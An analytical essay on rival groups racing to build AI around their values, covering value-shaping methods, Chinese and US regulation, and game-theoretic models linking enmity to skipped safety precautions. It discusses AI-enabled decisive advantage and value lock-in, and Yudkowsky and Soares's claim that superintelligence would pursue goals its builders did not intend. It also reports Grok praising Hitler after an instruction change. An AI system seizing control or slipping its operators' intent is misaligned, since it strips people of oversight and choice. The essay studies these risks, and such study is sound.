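# Races to Build AI Around Rival Groups' Values, and the Case for Aggregating Values Inclusively

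## What a race over an AI's values is

A race over an AI's values is a contest between groups to build powerful AI first, partly so that it follows their values and not a rival's. An AI system's builders have a good deal of say over what it helps with, what it refuses and what counts as a good result. If such systems come to teach children, advise officials or run services everyone depends on, people who disagree about how to live have a reason to care who builds them.

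Suppose that two groups, one devout and one secular, are each developing a system of this kind. The devout group fears an AI that would treat its faith as an error and teach the next generation to abandon it. The secular group fears an AI that would enforce religious law. Each group mainly worries about what the rival's AI would do if it worked as intended, so each has a motive to finish first. To save time, each may skip tests that it would have run without a rival, which makes an accident that harms both more likely. Would the motive to finish first weaken if both groups knew beforehand that the AI would take account of both groups' preferences, whoever built it?

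Better engineering does not remove the motive to race. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals or follow the rules that someone intends for it, and the two groups disagree about who that someone should be. A group's *enmity*, written *e*, is how much it minds losing. It runs from 0 (the rival's success is as good as its own) to 1 (the rival's success is as bad as a disaster). If a group values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, it values the rival's success at 1 − *e*. Winning is therefore better for the group than letting the rival win safely by 1 − (1 − *e*) = *e*. A group with *e* = 0.1 has little to race for, while a group with *e* = 0.9 sees the rival's victory as only slightly better than a disaster.

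### How values enter a model

Suppose a young woman asks a chatbot whether she should marry the man her parents have chosen. The chatbot's developers can shape the answer at several stages.

The devout group and the secular group both start with the training data. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, first learns to continue text, much of it from the internet. The devout group could add sermons to that text, and the secular group could leave them out. Developers also write sample answers by hand and train the model to imitate them, which is a more direct way to teach it a particular view of marriage.

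The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of which of its answers are better. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. People see two answers to the same question and pick one. Developers then build a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer, and fit its scores to many such choices as closely as possible. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A group can put its values into the chatbot by choosing the judges or by choosing what they look for ("helpful", say, or "unbiased"). Developers have found judges through crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk and contractors such as Scale AI.

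Conitzer and colleagues point out that the method assumes all the judgments are noisy readings of one true scale of quality. If six judges in ten tell the young woman to obey her parents and four tell her to please herself, no such scale exists. The reward model still gives the advice to obey a higher score. Training can then push the chatbot towards giving that advice nearly every time, even though nobody decided to ignore the minority.

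A *constitution* is a written list of principles that a model is trained to follow. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced a version of this method in 2022. The model drafts an answer, then revises it several times, each time to fit a principle from the list. The developers train on the final drafts. They also have a model compare pairs of answers against the principles, and these comparisons replace the human judgments used in RLHF. Bai and colleagues admitted that they wrote their first list "in a fairly ad-hoc way", for research purposes. Constitutions are attractive to groups with strong convictions because a few people can write one in an afternoon.

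Last, whoever puts the model into a product can give it written instructions that it receives before the user's first message, such as to answer family questions according to the teaching of a particular church. These instructions require no training and take minutes to change.

Developers can revise most of these choices. They can retrain a model on a different set of judgments, and can rewrite the constitution or the deployment instructions at any time. Building first therefore settles an AI's values only while the builder, or someone who agrees with the builder, controls the system.

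### Three contests

Talk of an "AI race" runs together contests with very different stakes.

In one of them the prize is a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this as enough of an advantage to achieve complete world domination. Whether a technology provides it depends on the holder's situation, so one that would have been enough in the year 1000 may not be enough today. The size of the gap between the leader and everyone else is therefore what matters. The winner could choose the values of the AI that governs everybody's future and stop anyone from building another. The losers could recover only if the winner let them. The worst case for them is *value lock-in*, in which one set of values controls the future and can no longer be replaced. People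 often compare a decisive advantage in AI with the years after 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The United States did not use them to rule the world, and people still dispute whether it could have. A lead in AI might also prove too small, or its holder might show restraint, but a group that expects to lose has to decide how far it is willing to depend on either.

A contest for users in a market is much less final. The winner gets revenue and some influence over what its customers read and believe. The losers keep their values, their institutions and usually the chance to try again. Conitzer and colleagues compare the situation to diners who cannot agree on a restaurant and go to different ones. People who think an existing AI serves them badly might likewise pool their resources and build their own. A small religious community may be unable to afford a good model, which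 is a loss, but it is still free to build one or do without.

Groups can also fight over the rules of one dominant system. A national government, for example, might want a single AI to help run its services. Conitzer and colleagues use the American federal government as their example, and remark that adopting two systems would be "tantamount to splitting the country in two". The winner writes rules that also apply to its opponents. It need not have built the system, because a legislature, a regulator or a company's board can decide what a system made by others will do. Losers can recover if they keep their votes and the rules can be amended, as an ordinary law can. The danger is in making the amendment procedure itself permanent. Yudkowsky (2004) made this point in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early proposal for what an AI far more capable than people should be built to do. He argued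 that programmers who permanently settle how people's wishes are to interact would have to get it exactly right on the first try, because any mistake would last forever.

A commercial race can turn into a race over an AI's values. Revenue from users pays for computing power, and a company that wins enough of the market may end up supplying the one system on which a whole country relies. But the pressure to hurry for the sake of one's values differs greatly between the two races. A group that expects another chance next year has little reason of this kind to skip a safety test, while a group that believes second place is permanent has a strong one, even if that belief is false.

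### Values, profit and security

In a race over an AI's values, the rivals want AI to do different things, so they would still disagree if no money or military danger were involved. Many other rivals in AI want much the same kind of system. Two companies may both want to build a capable, inoffensive assistant that businesses will pay for, and compete over who gets paid. Two states may each want a system that defends its territory and obeys its commanders, and each fears the other's system.

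Most actual races will have more than one motive, so it helps to ask what offer would make a group slow down. A company racing for profit would accept a large enough share of the rival's earnings and would not much mind what the rival's chatbot told people about marriage. A state racing for security would want limits on the rival's military systems and a way to verify them. Neither offer would satisfy the devout group, but it might well slow down if it learned that the rival's AI would respect the group's faith, even if the rival owned the system and kept all the revenue.

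A harder case is a state that says it is racing for security but also expects its way of life to spread if it wins. Its officials say that a rival's lead would leave the country open to attack. They also look forward to other countries using their AI and absorbing some of their ideas about law, family and free speech. To tell whether the state is racing to spread its way of life or merely expects to, we can ask what it would do if it were offered security alone. Suppose the rival accepts military limits that inspectors can verify, but goes on selling AI that carries its own values around the world. If the state now slows down, it was racing for security, and the spread of its way of life was a welcome side effect. If it keeps up the same pace, then either it distrusts the inspectors or values mattered more to it than the officials admitted. What a government would give up is stronger evidence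 of its motives than what it says about them, since a budget is easier to defend as protecting security than as spreading a way of life.

Some states will not fit the distinction. A government may count the survival of its political or religious order as part of national security, and it would then see a foreign AI that persuades its citizens to want a different order as a threat, even without a military attack. The wish not to be conquered is also a preference, so a procedure that counted everyone's preferences would have to count it. But the procedure could calm a frightened state only if the state saw a *credible commitment*, meaning a promise that rivals can rely on because breaking it is impossible, damaging to whoever breaks it, or certain to be noticed.

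The distinction still matters in mixed cases, because a remedy aimed at values can do only so much when the enmity also has other sources. A state's enmity towards its rival might be 0.8, for example, with 0.5 coming from fear of attack and 0.3 from dislike of how the rival would have people live. (The figures are illustrative, and motives may not add up so neatly.) A procedure that fully answered the complaint about values but did nothing about the fear would leave the enmity at 0.5, which may or may not be low enough to change the state's behaviour.

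### What inclusive aggregation means

*Inclusive aggregation* means setting an AI's goals or rules by a procedure that counts the preferences of all affected groups, including those that did not build it. A group has *standing* if the procedure counts its preferences. The procedure needs a *social choice rule*, a fixed method for turning many people's preferences into one collective decision. Majority voting is the most familiar example. The devout group and the secular group would each have standing, even if the other built the AI first.

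Conitzer and colleagues expect that choosing such a procedure with care will produce a fairer system, more accurate feedback on questions of fact, and broader buy-in. They can cite research on voting over factual questions to support the claim about accuracy, but they offer no evidence for the claim about buy-in, which is the one relevant to racing. They also warn that ad hoc methods may "create a basis for conflict" between groups, or between the AI systems that represent them.

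Inclusive aggregation is different from neutrality, though people easily confuse the two. A neutral AI would take no side, and might answer the young woman by laying out the case for obeying her parents and the case for refusing. A single company could design such an AI without consulting anyone, and the devout group may feel that presenting obedience as one option among others already takes the other side. An inclusive procedure can produce an AI that takes a definite side, if the preferences add up that way. Using such a procedure isn't neutral either. Yudkowsky, who wanted to refer the choice of an AI's goals back to humanity, conceded that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

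Personalisation gives each person or community an AI that follows its own preferences, so a devout family and a secular one get different advice. This works where people's choices have little effect on each other. It does not settle what a shared system should do about a school curriculum or a border, and someone still has to decide how far one person's AI may go in dealing with another person. Yudkowsky thought that an AI serving each individual's wishes would make sense as an eventual outcome but not as a starting point. People who start with a collective procedure can vote to replace it with separate ones, but if they start with separate ones, they have no shared way to reverse that choice. He also raised the problem of infants, because someone has to decide who counts as an individual before an AI can serve each individual's wishes.

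Sharing profits is a different remedy, which would give the losers money without changing the AI's goals. The devout group could receive a generous yearly payment from a system that still teaches the group's children that their religion is false, or it could have full standing in deciding what the system teaches and receive none of the revenue.

The idea has changed a good deal in twenty years. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which is roughly what people would agree on wanting "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". One of his stated aims was to give people no motive to fight over how the AI starts out. His later restatement, in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, confines the AI to what most existing humans, extrapolated this way, would predictably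 want in common. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading guide to the book, presents the principle as something rivals could sign up to early, before anyone knows who stands to gain most. Conitzer and colleagues, writing after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, asked whose feedback should shape the language models that companies were already selling, what form it should take, and by what rule developers should combine it. They work mainly with judgments people actually give, whereas CEV depends on a machine's forecast of what people would judge after much learning and thought. The difference matters to a group deciding whether to stop racing,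 because it can check how a procedure counted its votes but would have to take a forecast of its own wiser wishes largely on trust.

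## Whether a group can put its own values into an AI

The devout group has a reason to finish first only if the AI it builds will follow its faith. If the group adds the sermons, picks the judges and writes the constitution, but its chatbot still gives the young woman much the same advice about marriage as the secular group's would, the group has taken its risks for nothing. Governments and companies have already tried to give AI systems particular values, and researchers have begun to measure how well the systems' answers reflect the intended values.

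### What governments and companies have tried

China has the most far-reaching rule. In April 2023 its internet regulator published a draft under which AI-generated content "should embody core socialist values" and must not subvert state power, as Hong Kong Free Press reported in *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). These values are an official Communist Party list that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. The final measures took effect that August and still apply. They require providers to respect these values and avoid content that the authorities forbid, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Services that could sway public opinion must also pass an assessment and join a register. By 31 October 2026 the national register listed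 1,245 services, and there were 955 further applications that run on a model already registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These figures count filings, so they are a poor guide to how many separate models exist.

Chinese officials also treat a breach as a security matter. A September 2025 guide, described by a law firm in Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, classes serious violations of core socialist values with large data leaks. A provider must report them immediately if five occur within 24 hours, if they affect more than 10,000 users, or if they might do social harm. In December 2025 the regulator proposed extending this duty to chatbots that imitate human companions, as Picozza (2026) reports in *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*. All these rules concern what a service tells the public. A company might satisfy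 many of them by filtering a chatbot's answers, without changing what the underlying model has learned about family or duty.

The American programme covers only what the federal government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a dogma that developers must not build in, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. Developers may still encode a partisan judgment if the user asks for it or can readily see it, and they can meet that condition by disclosing the instructions they give the model. Supporters can call this a demand for neutrality, but someone who regards systemic racism as a fact about American history will think the government has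 taken a side.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) gave agencies detailed instructions on what to request from sellers. The minimum is an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask about the model's standing instructions, its filters, and how it responds to paired political questions. Hickok (2026) objected that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

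By autumn 2026 two of the biggest buyers had adopted different requirements. A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan judgments, and asks for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government keeps a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes reflected how "unworkable" the original requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The Pentagon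 kept the original principles. On 20 October it told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them standard contract language, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Its contractors have 15 business days to respond to a complaint about a model's answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

Elon Musk's company xAI is the best-known private case. Musk has said that he wants its chatbot, Grok, to seek the truth as far as possible, and has criticised rival chatbots as too politically correct. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised, blamed instructions that it had added, and removed them. A few lines of text had greatly changed Grok's answers, but in a way that xAI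 itself disowned.

Other states want their own models. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to develop Arabic language models. India is spending about 1.14 billion dollars on a programme that combines public computing power with privately built tools, including Sarvam AI's language models. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) describe both programmes and list four things a country needs for control over its AI: data, computing power, control over the models themselves, and "normative alignment", which means embedding local languages, values and cultural priorities.

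Singh and Sengupta's mathematical model makes normative alignment look rather easy to buy. The formula is N = 1 − exp(−ax), where x is the money a country spends on norms and a is how effectively it spends it. N starts at 0 and approaches 1, with diminishing returns to spending. It is 0.63 when ax is 1 and 0.86 when ax is 2. Nothing else enters the formula, so a country could in principle approach full normative alignment with poor data and somebody else's model. That seems wrong if a model picks up its values from the text it learns from, or from a foreign model that its developers started with. Singh and Sengupta raise a similar worry when they warn that updates and training on user feedback may gradually change a model that began under national control.

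A single answer from a foreign model can also lead a government to want a national one. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets, as disputed between Japan and South Korea. The South Korean government does not accept that there is a dispute, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answer set off Korean efforts to build models that would reflect the national position. The paper also points out that technology companies now sell "sovereign" models and data centres to governments, which lets the companies define what sovereignty means. A government may buy such a model and learn very little about where the opinions in the model's answers came from.

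### What Chinese and American models answer

If national programmes worked as their sponsors hope, Chinese models should resemble Chinese people more than American models do. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten models from each country. The Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The American models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

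Each model answered two questionnaires that people had already filled in. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, for example that children should learn to be loyal to their country. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5. The second consists of 19 questions the researchers took from the World Values Survey, in which respondents rate from 1 to 10 whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism are ever justifiable. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants for the first questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants for the second.

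The researchers asked the questions in English and in Chinese, and told the model that it was Chinese, that it was American, or nothing about its nationality. Each model answered the questionnaires 20 times in each of the six resulting conditions. To compare a model with a person, the researchers first adjusted each respondent's ratings to average zero, which removes any tendency to rate everything high or low. They then calculated the *cosine similarity* of the two sets of answers. A value of 1 means that the two sets follow the same pattern, 0 that their patterns are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite.

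All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, when the researchers assigned no nationality, the models' similarity to American participants was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese participants. The developer's country changed this gap by only 0.03, so it was roughly 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones. On the moral questionnaire the gap was about 0.175, and without an assigned nationality the developer's country did not detectably change it.

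The researchers also measured how much closer a model came to a population when something about the model or the question matched that population.

| What matched the human population | Gain in similarity, Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Gain in similarity, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the questions | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Nationality given to the model | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Country of the developer | 0.004 | 0.008 |

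On these measures, writing to a model in Chinese therefore brings it closer to Chinese opinion than having a Chinese company develop it, though neither brings it very close.

Much of the gap on the moral questionnaire came from the care questions, where American participants and the models rated statements about protecting others from harm very highly and Chinese participants gave them average ratings. On the World Values Survey, answers from the models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than those from the Chinese participants, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Chinese models' answers were on average slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American models' answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer's country determines a model's moral views.

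This evidence has weaknesses. Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and Ernie 4.5, refused to answer some survey questions, so the main World Values Survey comparison leaves them out. The moral questionnaire separates the two populations poorly, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, though the models' answers leaned towards the Americans' much more strongly than that. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

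A more serious problem with using the study to judge China's rule is that it measured closeness to Chinese people's values. The Chinese government wants content that respects the Party's list and does not threaten the state, and has never asked for an AI that shares the average citizen's view of casual sex. The comparison also left out the survey questions on security and political regimes because the data contained no Chinese answers to them. A chatbot that expressed American views on divorce but declined to criticise the Party might still satisfy the regulator. Haslett and colleagues conclude that Chinese models tend to reinforce American values despite Beijing's directive. That seems right for personal morality, but their data don't show whether the directive works on politics, where officials probably care most.

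Earlier evidence is mixed. Haslett and colleagues discuss a study by Liu and others (2024) in which two American models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, expressed individualist values and two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist values. They criticise the study for using 30 Chinese students as a stand-in for Western opinion. This criticism weakens the comparison with people, but it does not account for the difference between the models. Still, four older models are weak evidence that a model's origin decides its values.

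Two studies from 2025 tested whether instructions can get a model to adopt a particular outlook. Münker tried to steer models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba towards liberal or conservative values, with limited success. Qi and others told GPT-3.5 to answer as a person from a given country, which reduced its bias towards dominant populations but did not remove it. Of the methods open to a developer, giving instructions requires the fewest resources. A group that also controlled the training data and the judges might do better.

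### Why models depart from what their sponsors intended

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain why Chinese models give American-sounding answers to these questionnaires, because even developers who publish their models keep the training data secret. Haslett and colleagues speculate about the reasons. Their simplest explanation is that all the models are trained on the same text. About half of the text on the web is in English, and a developer who needs as much text as possible can't easily leave that half out. The devout group would have an even bigger problem, since all the sermons ever printed would be a small part of the text a modern model is trained on.

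Developers also copy from one another. In *distillation*, a company trains a smaller or cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, and the new model may absorb the stronger model's opinions along with its skills. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with its models, and users have seen DeepSeek's chatbot claim to be GPT-4. If the allegation is true, a Chinese company saved a lot of money and also took on some of the attitudes of a Californian one. Distillation can't fully explain where models' opinions come from, because the stronger model must have got its opinions from somewhere too.

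A third possible source is the last stage of training, in which many developers reward answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire calls care, the area where American and Chinese participants differed most, although the aim sounds neutral enough for engineers in Beijing and San Francisco to share. People also disagree about what harms a child, and a parent who thinks smacking teaches respect would not see a chatbot's advice against it as merely harmless. Engineers who use a standard training recipe may adopt a moral outlook without having chosen it, although Haslett and colleagues allow that some Chinese companies may have chosen it deliberately.

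Questionnaires can mislead as well, because they record the number a model gives when a researcher demands one. The young woman in the earlier example would get several paragraphs of advice, perhaps after explaining that her parents had threatened to cut her off. A model that rates disobedience as acceptable might still steer her towards obedience when she sounds frightened, or the other way round. Survey answers also seem fragile. In the study, Claude Opus 4, Ernie 4.5 and GPT-4o refused some of the questions when the prompt left out nationality, but answered once the researchers told them that they were Chinese or American. If one added sentence decides whether a model gives any opinion on abortion, we should be careful about reading the number as a settled value that will guide what the model does elsewhere.

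A group thinking of racing can correct a bad set of judges in weeks. Training without the common stock of text or a stronger rival's answers would cost far more and would probably produce a worse model. The group may then have to choose between a capable AI with other people's assumptions and a weaker one with more of its own.

### Whether anyone's values would govern a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the premise of the race in the case of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the book's online material, they call the question of whose values to use "moot" because nobody can put any particular goals into an AI. They argue that present methods do not produce systems that do what their operators intend. Engineers would normally learn to fix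 this by trial and error, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mistake with a superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, from the same material, they add that an AI does not acquire people's preferences just because they are close to it. They therefore think it makes no difference whether good or bad people build superintelligence first.

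If they are right, winning the race is worth less, and the measure of enmity from the previous section can be used to calculate how much less. Let *p* be the probability that a finished AI follows its builder's values, and count every other result as a disaster worth 0. A group with enmity *e* then values winning at *p* and losing at *p*(1 − *e*), so finishing first is worth *p* − *p*(1 − *e*) = *pe*. A group with enmity of 0.9 gains 0.9 from winning if *p* is 1, and 0.09 if *p* is 0.1. If *p* is 0, it gains nothing, however much it hates its rival. Yudkowsky and Soares give today's engineers almost no chance of success, so in their view a group would gain almost nothing by finishing first.

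The formula assumes that both groups are equally likely to succeed. A group that thinks it is much more careful than its rival has a reason to go first even when *e* is 0, because it expects the rival to blunder. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody is careful enough for this to matter.

Developers can steer the systems they have now. xAI changed Grok's behaviour with a few instructions, and writing to a model in Chinese shifts its answers a little towards Chinese opinion. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who are concerned with what a far more capable system would pursue once nobody could correct it. Adopting a persona when told to shows only that a chatbot can follow an instruction. If anything, Grok's praise of Hitler is a mild example of the problem they describe.

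But the reply does limit their argument to contests for a decisive advantage through superintelligence. A group that wants to win users, or to write the rules for one government's AI, can get much of what it wants from a weaker system that usually does as its developers ask and can be retrained when it doesn't. A ministry that buys a model for schools needs acceptable answers in most lessons, which is a far lower standard than safely handing the future over to an AI. In these contests *p* is well above 0, though the studies of Chinese and American models suggest it is well below 1.

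A race can begin even when winning is worth little, because groups act on the *p* they believe in. Suppose the true *p* is 0.05 but the devout group believes it is 0.9. With enmity of 0.9, the group will race as though winning were worth 0.81, when it is worth 0.045. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that falsely believing that the first builder gets to decide what a superintelligence does would lead to "a suicide race", and they urge leaders to stop discussing superintelligence as a prize.

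There is fair evidence that governments believe values can be put into an AI. Saudi Arabia and India are paying for national models, and American officials worry about what other states may have done to their own models. Under the GSA's clause, a contractor must disclose whether anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. This rule makes sense only if officials think a foreign government could change a model in a way that matters. There is less evidence that this belief leads states to race. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) diagram a race in which a threat from an adversary prompts a state to put more workers, electricity and computing power into AI, and the adversary responds in kind. They present this as a hypothesis, without data, and it concerns national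 power more than ways of life.

Better measurements might weaken the belief, but they could also make a group try harder to put its own values into an AI. A Chinese official who read that Chinese models answer like Americans might decide that the contest over values matters less than he had thought, or that Chinese companies must collect more Chinese text, stop copying American models and train their own judges. South Korea did something like the latter after GPT-4's answer about Dokdo.

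## How enmity between rivals lowers safety

Suppose that the devout group and the secular group could each build an AI that followed its own values, and that careful work takes time. Each group has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this decision, and much of the later work on AI races either extends or disputes it. The measure of enmity, *e*, comes from this model.

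### Choosing how careful to be

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety it adds. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. As before, a team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

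The larger *μ* is, the more ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is large, the weaker of two teams usually can't make up for its lower ability by dropping its precautions. If *μ* is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able, and whichever takes the fewest precautions wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is the one in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They all face the same decision, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

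- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its project is now less likely to succeed by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

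With two teams and *μ* = 1, an enmity of 0.9 leads each team to choose a safety level of about 0.56, so the chance of disaster is 44%. At an enmity of 0.5, neither team gains by lowering its safety, and the chance is zero. The number of teams matters as much as their enmity, because the formula contains only the product *en*. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a third and a fourth faith joined the contest, all the groups would have to mind losing much less to keep the risk the same.

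### What the teams know about each other

Real rivals usually know something about their own progress. When each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', a strong team can take more care than a weak one. Each team's equilibrium safety is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. For two teams, the formula is *x*/(1 + *e*).

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can match it by choosing *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the runner-up's enmity. The runner-up therefore gives up as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses the highest safety within that limit. With a gap of 0.3, the leader can take full precautions if the runner-up's enmity is 0.3,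 but chooses a safety of only 0.33 if it is 0.9.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, with *μ* = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but by very different amounts. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 removes all of the risk when teams have no information about capabilities, over a third when that information is public, and only a sixth when it is private, so that each team knows only its own capability. The state in the earlier example has an enmity of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from dislike of how its rival would have people live. If the rival felt the same and some arrangement settled the complaint about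 values on both sides, lowering enmity to 0.5, the risk would fall from 0.38 to 0 with no information, from 0.59 to 0.42 with public information, and from 0.63 to 0.56 with private information.

Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for a real contest, so these numbers are not forecasts. The model also gives every team the same enmity, so it doesn't cover a tolerant group facing a hostile one. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. This omission matters more for conflicts over values than for commercial ones, because some people would rather die than live under another religion's law.

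### Why very low enmity may not be enough

For two teams with private information and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − 2/(3(1 + *e*)), which falls only towards 1/3 as *e* shrinks towards 0. This limit seems too high, because two groups that hardly care which of them wins should have no trouble being careful. If *e* is exactly 0, both can take full precautions without either having a reason to take fewer.

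The weakest teams are the first to cut safety. Suppose that both teams plan on total safety and that enmity is 0.01. A team with capability *x* then wins with probability *x*. If it cuts its safety by *ε*, it loses *εx* and gains 0.01*ε*, so the cut benefits any team with a capability below 0.01. Such a team rarely wins, so it has little to lose. A slightly stronger team now risks losing to a weaker, less safe rival. Even without hostility, it cuts its own safety a little to stay ahead, because its victory would be safer than the rival's. This gives the next stronger team the same reason to cut safety, and so on up to the strongest.

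By the end, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety of almost exactly *x*. All the scores are nearly equal, so a team that took more care would lose the race to a less careful one. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.

Under these assumptions, making rivals more tolerant can't by itself bring the risk below a third. This minimum is lower when ability matters more (1/12 for *μ* = 2), but tolerance doesn't change *μ*. If the real contest is like this, a group that works hard to reassure its rival may gain little extra safety.

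### Luck and shared precautions

That floor depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this rule in a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. If *m* is 10, a lead of 0.1 wins 73% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 99% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the rule approaches the 2013 rule.

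When luck plays some part in the race, even the weakest state might win while taking full precautions, so it has something to lose by cutting them. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that under private information safety rises to 1 as enmity approaches 0. Their equations also imply that if the rival takes full precautions, a state can't gain by cutting its own when enmity *e* is 1/*m* or less. A state that wins with probability *P* loses *εP* by cutting its safety by *ε*. The cut raises its chance of winning by at most *εmP*, and it values that extra chance at *e* per unit, so it gains at most *eεmP*. The threshold for enmity is 0.1 when *m* is 10 and 0.01 when *m* is 100.

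How tolerant rivals need to be thus depends on how predictable the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily to build one quickly, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the theory but doesn't really test it, because the war was also changing in those years.

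Whatever the states know about each other, higher enmity either lowers the safety they choose or leaves it unchanged. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace enmity to two sources: how hostile the states already are, and how much power the technology gives the winner. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks to beat Britain to the bomb than to beat Germany. But even bitter rivals are unlikely to take many risks to be first with a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm. The devout group's enmity could therefore fall without anyone becoming more tolerant, if the secular group's AI gave its builders less power over everyone else.

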